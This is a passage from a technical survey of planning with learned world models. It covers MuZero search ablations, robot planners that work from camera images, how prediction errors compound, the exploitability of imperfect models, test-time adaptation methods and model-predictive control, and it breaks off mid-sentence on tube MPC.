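MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose the actions that generate its training data, and to act after training. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three simulated control problems. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full MuZero.

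| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and acting after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training. Searching at the moment of action added about ten points at the median and was crucial in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum).

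When Hamrick and colleagues increased the search to 625 simulations on the tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 points below the standard agent's. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median only about two points above the standard agent's, so a better model would have helped little in most of these tasks. In Ms. Pacman, the exception, the score more than doubled, but the simulator also provided information that is normally hidden, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

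These small gains don't show that search is unimportant for robustness, because a median score, like an average, hardly registers rare disasters.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of favouring those the policy recommends. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator, which is a more worrying result for anyone who wants to use search as a safety check. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a five-step search tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. That agent did substantially worse than the policy without search, probably because the value network had learned from states the policy usually reaches and made larger errors about the rest.

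### Can a learned model catch the policy's mistakes?

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a similar weakness in the model itself. They trained 80 MuZero agents in total on three games: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the rewards that the model predicted with those the actions would really earn:

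error = |true discounted reward − predicted discounted reward|

For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over a step or two and grew as the model predicted further ahead. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search that uses such a model can therefore find an improvement without identifying it as one.

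To see how this affects planning, they removed the value network and scored positions by playing random actions in the model. They also ran the search without the policy's guidance, giving every action the same prior probability. Unguided search had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy's guidance restored, search improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the policy.

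In both AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy guides the search and makes it more efficient. In MuZero, this guidance also keeps the search where the learned model is accurate. He et al. found that in Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were smaller on paths explored with the policy's guidance than on paths explored without it.

This is a serious limitation if the search is meant to catch the policy's mistakes. To correct a mistake, the search has to try an action that the policy rates poorly and correctly predict that it turns out well. Suppose the way round a cable on the living-room floor takes three turns, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.1. Only one recorded run in a thousand contains the whole detour, so the model has little data on where it leads. The accuracy of a simulator built from known rules doesn't depend on what the policy usually does, so it doesn't have this problem.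 With a learned model, searching further from the policy's usual actions can catch more of its mistakes, but it relies on predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

Planning with a learned model can still correct some mistakes. In all three games, the complete MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. Search probably corrects mistakes mostly in situations the agent meets often and for actions it has tried reasonably often. More varied training data should widen that range. For example, Assran and colleagues trained their robot model on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the data included missed grasps and what followed them.

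### Planning for simulated robots

Many robots with latent world models plan towards a goal given as an image. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states. A planner then samples action sequences, predicts where each leads, and refines the ones that end closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first part of the best plan, then plans again from a new image.

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested several such models in simulation under familiar conditions. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder that other researchers trained on a large image collection, while PLDM and LeWM train their own encoders. The imitation policy copies recorded behaviour and does not plan.

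| Method | Push-T success | Cube success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation policy | 75% | 84% |

Planning clearly beat imitation only in Push-T, and only with LeWM and DINO-WM. In Cube, imitation beat two of the three planners and came within two points of the third. TD-MPC2, another planning method, scored only 12% and 4% after training on the same fixed recordings. The researchers suspect that its planner chose actions unlike any in the data, and that the model predicted their results wrongly. This would fit what He and colleagues found in MuZero.

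LeWM's main advantage is speed. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents each image much more compactly. It did worse than DINO-WM and PLDM at the simple task of navigating between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the anti-collapse term may be the cause, since it forces the latent states to spread out in many directions when the task varies in only a few.

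LeWAM, published in October 2026, trains a policy and a latent model together. The policy proposes actions and the model predicts their results, in alternation, until LeWAM has a set of complete plans. It then adjusts the actions in each plan to bring the predicted end state closer to the goal, with a small penalty for departing from the policy's proposal. Across ten simulated tasks, several of them harder than those above, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time and LeWM 50.9%. The gap was widest in Transport, one of the contact-heavy tasks, where LeWAM succeeded 83.3% of the time and LeWM 2.8%. LeWAM produced 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.62 for LeWM.

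Much of LeWAM's success comes from its policy, which succeeded 86.7% of the time across four tasks without planning. Adding planning raised the success rate further, by 14.7 percentage points in Push-T. In most tasks, the results above are for goals that the recorded behaviour reached within 25 steps. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal to 100 steps away in four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 46.2% of the time and LeWM 10.9%.

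### Planning for real robot arms

According to Fu and colleagues, DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWM have been tested as controllers only in simulation. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has been used to plan the movements of physical robots. Assran and colleagues first trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict their features. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They tested the system on the same type of arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

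The comparison systems were Octo, a policy trained by imitation, and Cosmos, a model that generates video. The figures for V-JEPA 2 and Octo are averages over ten trials in each laboratory. Cosmos was tested in one laboratory, with ten trials per task.

| Task on a real arm | V-JEPA 2 (plans) | Octo (does not plan) | Cosmos (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
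| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

With only 20 trials, the 95% interval around a success rate of 65% runs from about 43% to 82%. Even so, V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo in picking up and placing objects is too large to attribute to chance. Planning may not fully explain that lead, because the two systems also differ in their encoders and training data.

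V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action on one high-end consumer graphics card, and Cosmos took four minutes even though it evaluated a tenth as many candidates. Picking up and placing an object took 18 actions, so the computation took nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and would have taken more than an hour with Cosmos. A 16-second delay is acceptable for an arm working over a table, but too long for a robot that has to avoid a moving dog.

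The planner also looked only one action ahead in the timed comparison, and each action moved the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. It could complete longer tasks because people did part of the planning by supplying intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the task would need longer plans without these pictures, and that prediction errors and the number of possible action sequences both grow with the length of the plan. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

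Fu and colleagues also tested LeWAM on real robots, but they used only its policy, without planning. In 90 trials of placing, pushing and stacking objects, it succeeded 33.3% of the time. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, reached 38.9%, and π0.5, a much larger model that also takes language instructions, reached 28.9%. The planner's large gains in simulation therefore remain untested on physical robots.

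## How planning goes wrong when the model is wrong

Small prediction errors add up over a long plan, so the predicted future drifts away from what would actually happen. Choosing the plan with the best score makes the problem worse, since plans often score well because the model overrates them.

### Errors that grow with every imagined step

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound on how wrong a chain of one-step predictions can be. Let eₖ be the error after k steps, b the largest error the model makes in any single step, and L the largest factor by which the model can spread two nearby states apart in one step. Then

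eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + b

because each step stretches the old error by at most L and adds at most b of new error. Starting from no error, the total after K steps is at most

b · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

Suppose a household robot's model is wrong by up to 1 centimetre per step, and the robot plans 20 steps ahead. If L = 0.9, nearby states move closer together, as when a ball settles in a bowl, and the error stays below 9 centimetres. If L = 1, the error can reach 20 centimetres. If L = 1.2, nearby states move apart, as when a pole tips over, and the error can reach 1.9 metres.

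The bound is often too pessimistic because real errors partly cancel. In practice it can also be too optimistic, because the one-step error has to stay within b everywhere the plan goes. Engineers usually measure that error on data like the training data, and a drifting prediction soon leaves the range that data covers.

### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Choosing the plan with the highest score favours overrated plans, even when the model's errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose a robot compares ten familiar plans, each really worth 0.6, with 100 unfamiliar ones, each really worth 0.4. The model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 for the familiar plans and 0.1 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the best familiar plan scores 0.63 and the best unfamiliar plan scores 0.65, so the robot chooses an unfamiliar plan more often than not. Searching more plans makes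 this mistake more likely, because the best of 1,000 unfamiliar plans scores about 0.72 on average and nearly always beats the best familiar one.

Maes and colleagues found a similar problem in TD-MPC2, which had done badly on Push-T after training on fixed recordings. They plotted latent states and found that the expert's trajectories stayed within the recorded data, while TD-MPC2's quickly left it for regions where the model's predictions were unreliable. The same code worked well when the agent could keep collecting data, matching or beating a standard method that uses no model on nine simulated control tasks. Collecting data lets an agent see the real result of acting on a mistaken prediction and learn from it, which training only on fixed recordings does not allow.

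### The best plan in the model can be the worst in reality

A very small error is enough to turn a ranking upside down. Suppose a cleaning robot works on a landing and earns 1 for each step until it falls downstairs, after which it earns nothing. If it keeps to the wall, it never falls. If it keeps to the banister, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. The robot's model has the two sides swapped, so each of its probabilities is wrong by just one percentage point. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the returns are:

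| Policy | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the wall | 10 | 11 |
| Keep to the banister | 11 | 10 |

Policies that mix the two have values in between, so the best policy in the model is the worst in reality. With a horizon of 101 steps, the banister policy has a value of 101 in the model but 50.5 in reality.

The example adapts one from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, which makes the idea of a reversed ranking precise. Write J(π) for the real return of policy π and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

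J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with all slight variations on it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it is *trivial* (every policy has the same return) or *equivalent* to reality (the policies rank in the same order in both). Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this.

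By definition, a model that is not equivalent must rank some pair of policies differently from reality. The theorem adds that the model's mistakes cannot all be harmless ones, where it scores two policies as equal when one is really better but never ranks the worse one higher.

The proof treats a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The true return is a smooth function of this list, so at every policy it has a gradient, the direction of change that raises it fastest. The return predicted by the model has its own gradient. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy raises the predicted return but lowers the true return. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

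The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout some small region of policies. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that agree in a small region agree for all policies. The model would then rank every policy correctly, which the theorem has already ruled out.

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but a planner may never come across it. An agent that follows the model's gradient still improves in reality if that gradient is 30 degrees from the true one. The reversal may be tiny. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions, while a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Finally, a model can get every probability wrong and still rank policies correctly, so an inaccurate model is not necessarily "imperfect" in the theorem's sense.

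### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

For practical purposes, a designer wants to rule out large reversals. The paper calls a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, it derives a safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

- ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, measured in units of return.
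- δ is the model's error. For each state and action, take the largest gap between the real and the modelled probability of any set of next states. δ is the worst such gap over all states and actions.
- H is the longest effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at which the model is guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 permits a horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 permits 101. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, these horizons last about one second and ten seconds. Planning ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The landing example has an error of 0.01, a horizon of 11 and a reversal of 1, which is exactly at the limit, so no better guarantee is possible from δ alone.

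Reducing δ allows a larger increase in the number of steps if the tolerance is a fixed percentage of the best possible return. A reversal of 1 is 9% of that return over 11 steps but 1% over 101. If the designer accepts 10% in both cases, the same formula gives a limit of about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001.

Most models do better than the guarantee. The paper compares pairs of transition models in a small three-state problem with a horizon of 10. One pair, with δ = 0.81, had a largest reversal of 0.66, against a guaranteed limit of 8.79. Another pair had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a much larger reversal of 4.35. The size of the reversal depends most on which predictions are wrong, and δ does not measure that.

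The formula is also hard to apply to a real robot. Nobody can measure the worst error over all states and actions, and δ counts a prediction that is slightly off as completely wrong. If a model predicts a single next position and is always a millimetre off, then δ = 1 and the formula allows a horizon of only 1 + ε.

### Small changes in appearance

The models that plan from camera images fail under changes that would not trouble a person. Maes and colleagues changed one feature of the Push-T scene at a time and measured each planner's success rate. The rates before any change are lower than the 94% LeWM reached in their main test because the goals here came from random movements rather than expert demonstrations.

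| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The percentages under each change are all even numbers, which suggests that each comes from 50 episodes, so gaps of a few points mean little. The drops for LeWM and PLDM are far larger than that in all but one row. DINO-WM's success rate fell only slightly when the pusher or the block changed colour, perhaps because its image encoder had learned from a large and varied collection of images, but its success rate was already low before the changes.

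Repainting the background does not change how the block moves, so the problem must start with the encoder, which turns the unfamiliar image into a latent state that the predictor has not learned to handle. LeWM worked with white and green backgrounds but failed on most red, blue and purple ones. The target in the original scene is green, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of shapes.

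The model's prediction error gave little warning of failure. It rose as conditions became less familiar, but successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, even under strong shifts. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between prediction error and planning success in a reproduction of LeWM on a two-room navigation task. Among three trained models whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven, the more accurate ones planned better towards nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate model planned best, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than random actions would have taken them. This is one simple task with one training run per model, but it is enough to show that one-step accuracy can't replace a test of planning.

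Singh also tested the original researchers' model under both of their published evaluation settings. It reached 84% of goals set 25 frames ahead, but 14% of goals set 100 frames ahead, even though it was allowed three times as many steps for the farther goals. A world model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the distance to the goal.

### Imagining fewer steps

The oldest remedy is to stop each simulation before its errors get large. In MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent starts from a state it has actually visited, simulates a short branch from there, and trains its policy on that branch. Because each branch starts from a real state, errors have only a few steps to grow. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) cites these short branches as a way to reduce the build-up of errors.

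However, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may not predict where its actions eventually lead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured this on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. The planner predicted the results of five steps and chose the actions that ended closest to a target. With the simulator, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so nearly all of the shortfall came from planning too few steps ahead.

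Part of the problem was the score, which rewarded getting closer to the target at every moment. An arm that has to move around an object before grasping it must first move away from the target, and a five-step plan ends before the benefit appears.

For distant goals, a five-step planner that received no new images after starting succeeded in 23% of episodes. Frequent replanning from new images raised this to 30%, and planning all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. Longer plans helped despite the extra prediction error, which suggests that compounding error was less of an obstacle in these tasks than the bound allows. Training had prepared the model by making it predict from its own outputs for five steps. Neither longer training sequences nor a predictor 81 times larger extended the distance over which five-step plans were reliable.

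Another way to reduce the number of steps is to make each one longer. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a coarse model and a fine one, both trained on recordings of robot arms. For predictions 1.5 seconds or more ahead, one large jump by the coarse model was more accurate than a chain of small steps by the fine one. The coarse model can choose a distant goal while the fine model works out the movements. The Diffusion World Model, described by Zidan and colleagues, goes further by generating several future states at once, which avoids feeding predictions back in. It performed 44% better than one-step models on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no existing method eliminates the problem.

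### Updating the model during use

If conditions have changed since training, the agent can keep learning as it works. It can update its model to reduce the prediction error on the latest observations, but this teaches the model only about actions the agent has tried. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can't get round a table, the robot will never try, so the model's predictions about the routes the robot does take may become very accurate while the mistake remains.

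Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, published a method in October that addresses this by making the model optimistic. Their method, OpTTA, repeats four steps:

1. The planner imagines the results of 200 sequences of five actions and picks the best.
2. The agent carries out the first action and observes the result.
3. OpTTA adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss L = L_pred + α·L_plan.
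4. The planner tries again with the adjusted model, up to 30 times.

L_pred is the prediction error on the last five observed transitions. L_plan is the average distance from the goal along the imagined sequences. The actions stay fixed during the adjustment, so it can reduce L_plan only by making the model predict that those actions lead closer to the goal. The weight α sets how strongly the adjustment favors these optimistic predictions. After each task, the model returns to its original state.

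The table shows success rates for the unchanged model, for updates based on prediction error alone, and for OpTTA. The image corruptions include blur, noise and darkening. Reacher is an arm-reaching task. The recolouring row uses a different latent model from the other rows.

| Task | Frozen model | Prediction error only | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, corrupted images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
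| Reacher, corrupted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Two rooms, corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Push-T, recoloured objects | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Push-T, no change | 80.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% |

OpTTA gained an average of 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model across eight kinds of shifted test, while updating on prediction error alone gained 6.9. Both kinds of update made results worse in the two-room task, and Mete and colleagues do not know why. OpTTA also gained 12 points on Push-T without any shift, so some of its benefit comes from correcting ordinary flaws in the model. It lengthened each round of planning from 118 to 163 milliseconds with LeWM, and from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds with the larger DINO-WM.

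Biasing a model's errors in the planner's favour counters model exploitation here because the agent tests each optimistic prediction straight away. Either the action brings it closer to the goal, or the result corrects the model. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the bias, making the model slightly pessimistic, success fell below that of updating on prediction error alone. A failed push in a simulator does no damage, but a robot whose model was optimistic about the banister side of a landing might fall down the stairs before the model was corrected.

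### Estimating the change with the model frozen

A learned model may still be right about the world when the robot's machinery is at fault. A slipped joint, for instance, might turn every movement by ten degrees. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method, also called ACTUS, that leaves the model unchanged and works out what has happened to the commands.

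After each movement, ACTUS compares the observed latent state with the predicted one. It then computes how the prediction would have changed if the commands had been rotated, stretched or weakened before they reached the motors. These changes lie along a few specific directions in the latent space, and ACTUS uses only the part of the error along them. The total error is a poor signal because it includes the model's ordinary mistakes, and it can even fall when a fault makes the robot move less. Once the evidence passes a threshold, ACTUS estimates the distortion and reverses it in every later command.

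On Push-T, distorted commands cut the frozen planner's success from 87.3% to 65.0%, and ACTUS restored it to 86.2%. On the harder Cube task, success fell from 52.0% to 37.8% and recovered only to 43.2%. A planner given the true distortion at the same point reached 44.0%, so ACTUS's estimate of the distortion was good. The remaining loss came from movements made before the correction and from corrections that required commands beyond the robot's limits.

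OpTTA did worse than the frozen planner in these tests, at 60.0% and 34.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that it adjusted too many parameters to too few observations and so absorbed the fault into the model. The comparison favours ACTUS, which was built for this kind of fault, and the episodes were shorter than in OpTTA's own tests. ACTUS also pooled evidence from 50 episodes with the same distortion, as if 50 robots had developed the same fault at once. A single robot working through episodes in sequence needed up to 16 to get 86% of the benefit of knowing the true distortion.

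ACTUS has also worked on a physical arm. Li and colleagues offset the arm's base joint by ten degrees in a way its joint sensors could not detect. ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera, and its correction cut the typical reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5, about the same as the arm's normal variation between attempts. The method can flag a disturbance outside its list of distortions but cannot correct it, so it would not help with a repainted background.

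### Repairing the model from human preferences

The usual defence against model exploitation is to penalise plans where the model is uncertain, but this also keeps the agent away from situations where it might do well. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct the model where it is uncertain. People quickly spot a robot passing through a wall, even if they could not control the robot, so RENEW is designed to have a person choose the more realistic of two movements generated by the model.

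People comparing imagined routes have to be asked which is more realistic, not which is more successful. In one example, an imagined route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by cutting through a wall. Someone asked which route is better might choose the shorter one and reinforce the model's error.

For an imagined movement σ, let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. RENEW treats the probability that a person finds σ more realistic than σ′ as

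P(σ preferred to σ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ)))

and adjusts the model to fit the answers, which makes realistic movements more probable and impossible ones less so. To avoid wasting questions on what the model already knows, RENEW concentrates on situations in which three separately trained models disagree.

After 1,600 answers, the share of correct predictions rose from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10-by-10 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20-by-20 mazes. Questions about randomly chosen situations raised both shares to 93.2%. But training a model from scratch on preferences takes many more answers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

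The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, not from people, who would make mistakes. The main results also measure prediction, not planning. In the larger mazes, about one prediction in twenty was still wrong after the repair, and if the model wrongly predicts even one gap in a wall, a planner looking for the shortest route can choose a path that is blocked.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked real people to compare imagined clips from a car-racing game. Their system uses the answers to learn which outcomes people want and why, including reasons such as staying off the grass. This does not change the world model's predictions, so a car that has learned to avoid the grass may still drive onto it if the model misjudges a bend.

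## Model-predictive control

In model-predictive control (MPC), an agent makes a short plan, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from its actual state, so the method can tolerate some error in the model. Engineers also call it receding-horizon control because the end of the plan moves one step later each time the agent acts.

### The problem solved before each action

Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action. A controller that plans H steps ahead looks for the actions u₀, u₁ and so on that minimise

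Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + V(x_H), with k running from 0 to H−1

subject to these conditions:

- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where f is the model.
- Every xₖ lies in X and every uₖ lies in U, the states and actions that the designer allows.
- The last state, x_H, lies in a set X_f where it is safe for a plan to end.

The running cost ℓ measures the cost of each step, such as energy used or distance from a target. The terminal cost V represents the cost of everything that happens after the plan ends. A plan that breaks a constraint is ruled out, however low its total cost.

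The controller then works in a loop:

1. It estimates the current state from its sensors and uses it as x₀.
2. It solves the problem above.
3. It carries out u₀ and keeps the rest of the plan as a first guess for next time.
4. It observes what happened and returns to step 1.

Because the controller replans at each step, it can account for a new goal or obstacle immediately. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the model must be accurate enough and the optimisation must finish before the next action is due.

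### What feedback can correct

Suppose a robot balances on two wheels and x measures how far it leans. Its lean at the next step is

x′ = 1.2x + u + w

The lean grows by a fifth at every step, the motors push back with u, and w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction, such as a bump in the floor. If the robot plans ten steps and carries them all out without looking, the bumps can put it 2.6 away from the planned lean. Now let it look after each step and add a correction of −0.7 times its deviation from the plan. The deviation e then follows

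e′ = 1.2e − 0.7e + w = 0.5e + w

Each step halves the old error, so the total never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. Small model errors have the same effect as bumps. For example, if the true growth factor is 1.25, the prediction at a lean of 1 is off by 0.05, and this error shows up in the next observation.

This works only while a correction is still possible. Suppose the motors can push with at most 0.3. At a lean of 1, they can just hold the robot against the worst bump, because the lean grows by 0.2 and the bump adds 0.1. Beyond 1, a run of bad bumps can tip the robot over no matter how the motors respond. Beyond 1.5, it falls even on a smooth floor with the motors at full power, and replanning updates the prediction but can't prevent the fall. Web agents that plan with predicted pages, which the next section covers, face the same limit, since seeing that an order has gone through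 does not cancel it.

### Two ways to search by sampling

When the model is a neural network or the cost has sharp edges, exact optimisation can be hard, so many planners guess at action sequences and refine the guesses. One common way to do this is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. The planner draws many action sequences from a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each action, and clips them to the allowed range.
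2. It runs each sequence through the model and adds up the predicted cost.
3. It keeps the cheapest few, called the elite.
4. It moves the mean and spread of the bell curve to match the elite, and repeats.

After a few rounds, the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan and then replans. PETS, a planner described under "Ensembles of models and policies", runs this kind of search with several learned models at once.

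Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses all the samples instead of an elite. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, developed a version for fast driving:

1. The planner takes the unused part of its previous plan and makes over a thousand copies, each with different random changes.
2. It simulates every copy and computes its total cost S.
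3. It gives each copy a weight proportional to exp(−(S − S_min)/λ), where S_min is the lowest cost found.
4. It adds the weighted average of the random changes to the old plan, smooths the result and carries out the first action.

The parameter λ sets how strongly the average favors low-cost plans. With λ = 12.5, the value used on the car, a plan whose cost is 12.5 above the best plan's gets 37% of the best plan's weight, and one whose cost is 10,000 above it gets practically none. Plans that leave the track can therefore have almost no effect on the average, because leaving it adds up to 10,000 to a plan's cost. CEM gave equal weight to the best fifth of the samples, so if only a tenth of the samples stay on the track, half of the plans CEM averages leave it.

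Williams and colleagues tested both planners on a 22-kilogram car, a fifth of full size, on a dirt track. The car planned two seconds ahead, 40 times a second, with a neural network trained on 30 minutes of human driving. These are the shares of laps it completed, out of roughly 100 attempts per setting:

| Target speed and direction | MPPI | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, both directions | 100% | 100% |
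| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 91% |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 85% |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 66% |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | under 50% |

The figures exclude failures that the controller didn't cause, such as a lost GPS signal. CEM also drove faster at each target speed, which made its task harder, but speed does not explain the whole gap. On counter-clockwise laps, MPPI averaged 9.3 seconds at the top target speed with no failures, while CEM averaged 10.7 seconds at the middle target speed and failed on 9% of laps.

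All of MPPI's failures with this model came from the same error. On fast clockwise corners, the model predicted that the car would turn more sharply than the steering called for, but it turned less sharply and ran wide into the barrier. Replanning 40 times a second prevented a crash in about three laps out of four, but not in the rest, because every new plan repeated the same error.

Williams and colleagues also had to change the penalty for leaving the track when they used a real car. A fixed penalty worked well in a perfect simulator. On the dirt, a hard bump could throw the car so far off its plan that nearly every sample left the track somewhere, so the planner had almost nothing to average. They made the penalty decrease over the course of the plan, from 10,000 for leaving at once to about 2 for leaving at the very end.

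### A learned value beyond the horizon

A short plan can end before it reaches any reward. Suppose a robot plans five steps ahead and its charging dock is 20 steps away. No five-step plan reaches the dock, so every plan earns a reward of 0 and the planner cannot rank them. A learned value function fixes this by scoring the state where each plan ends. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the dock, a plan that drives five steps towards the dock scores 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, while one that drives five steps away scores 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21.

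Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built an agent on this idea. It encodes its observation as a latent state z and uses MPPI to find the action sequence with the highest score:

Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ Q(z_H, a_H), with h running from 0 to H−1

R is the predicted reward, and Q is the predicted return after the plan ends. A trained policy supplies some of the candidate sequences, which speeds up the search. The agent trains Q on the reward it received plus Q's own estimate for the next state. This can inflate errors, so the agent keeps five versions of Q and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random.

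Short plans help the agent stay within the safe horizon discussed in the previous section, but they make it rely more on Q, whose errors a planner can also exploit.

TD-MPC2 outperformed its main model-based and model-free competitors in all four groups of a 104-task simulated benchmark, using the same settings throughout. Hansen and colleagues use "robust" mostly to mean that the method needs little tuning, not that it can handle unfamiliar conditions or hostile opponents. It did badly in Maes and colleagues' tests when it had only fixed recordings to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems for it.

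*GP–RL–MPC* (2026) tested the terminal cost directly by comparing a controller that had a learned terminal cost with one that had none. Both used the same model, horizon and constraints, and faced the same disturbances. Over five training runs, the learned cost reduced the tracking error score by 77% to 86%.

### Making sure there will be a next plan

A controller that plans only a short time ahead can reach a state where no plan satisfies its constraints, even if every earlier plan did. Suppose a robot rolls towards a staircase at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. It plans one second ahead, and its only constraint is that it must not go over the edge within that second. If it brakes for the whole second, it travels 1.5 metres. When the edge is 1.8 metres away, the planner can therefore still satisfy the constraint, although the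 robot can no longer stop in time. If the robot continues at the same speed for another half metre, no plan satisfies the constraint.

*Recursive feasibility* means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. Designers usually ensure this through the final condition in the list above. They choose the set X_f so that a simple backup controller can keep the agent inside it for ever without breaking a constraint. For the robot, X_f could be all positions on the landing with zero speed. If a plan ends there, the controller can always build a next plan by dropping the action it has just carried out and adding "stay put" at the end, though this plan may not be the best one. This condition makes the controller cautious. With a one-second plan that has to end at rest, the robot can never drive faster than 1 metre per second.

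That argument assumes the agent ends up exactly where the model predicted. Tube MPC extends it to a world with bounded disturbances. The controller plans for an imaginary system without disturbances and adds a correction that keeps the real one nearby. For the balancing robot, let z be the planned lean and v the planned push. The real push is

u = v − 0.7(x − z)

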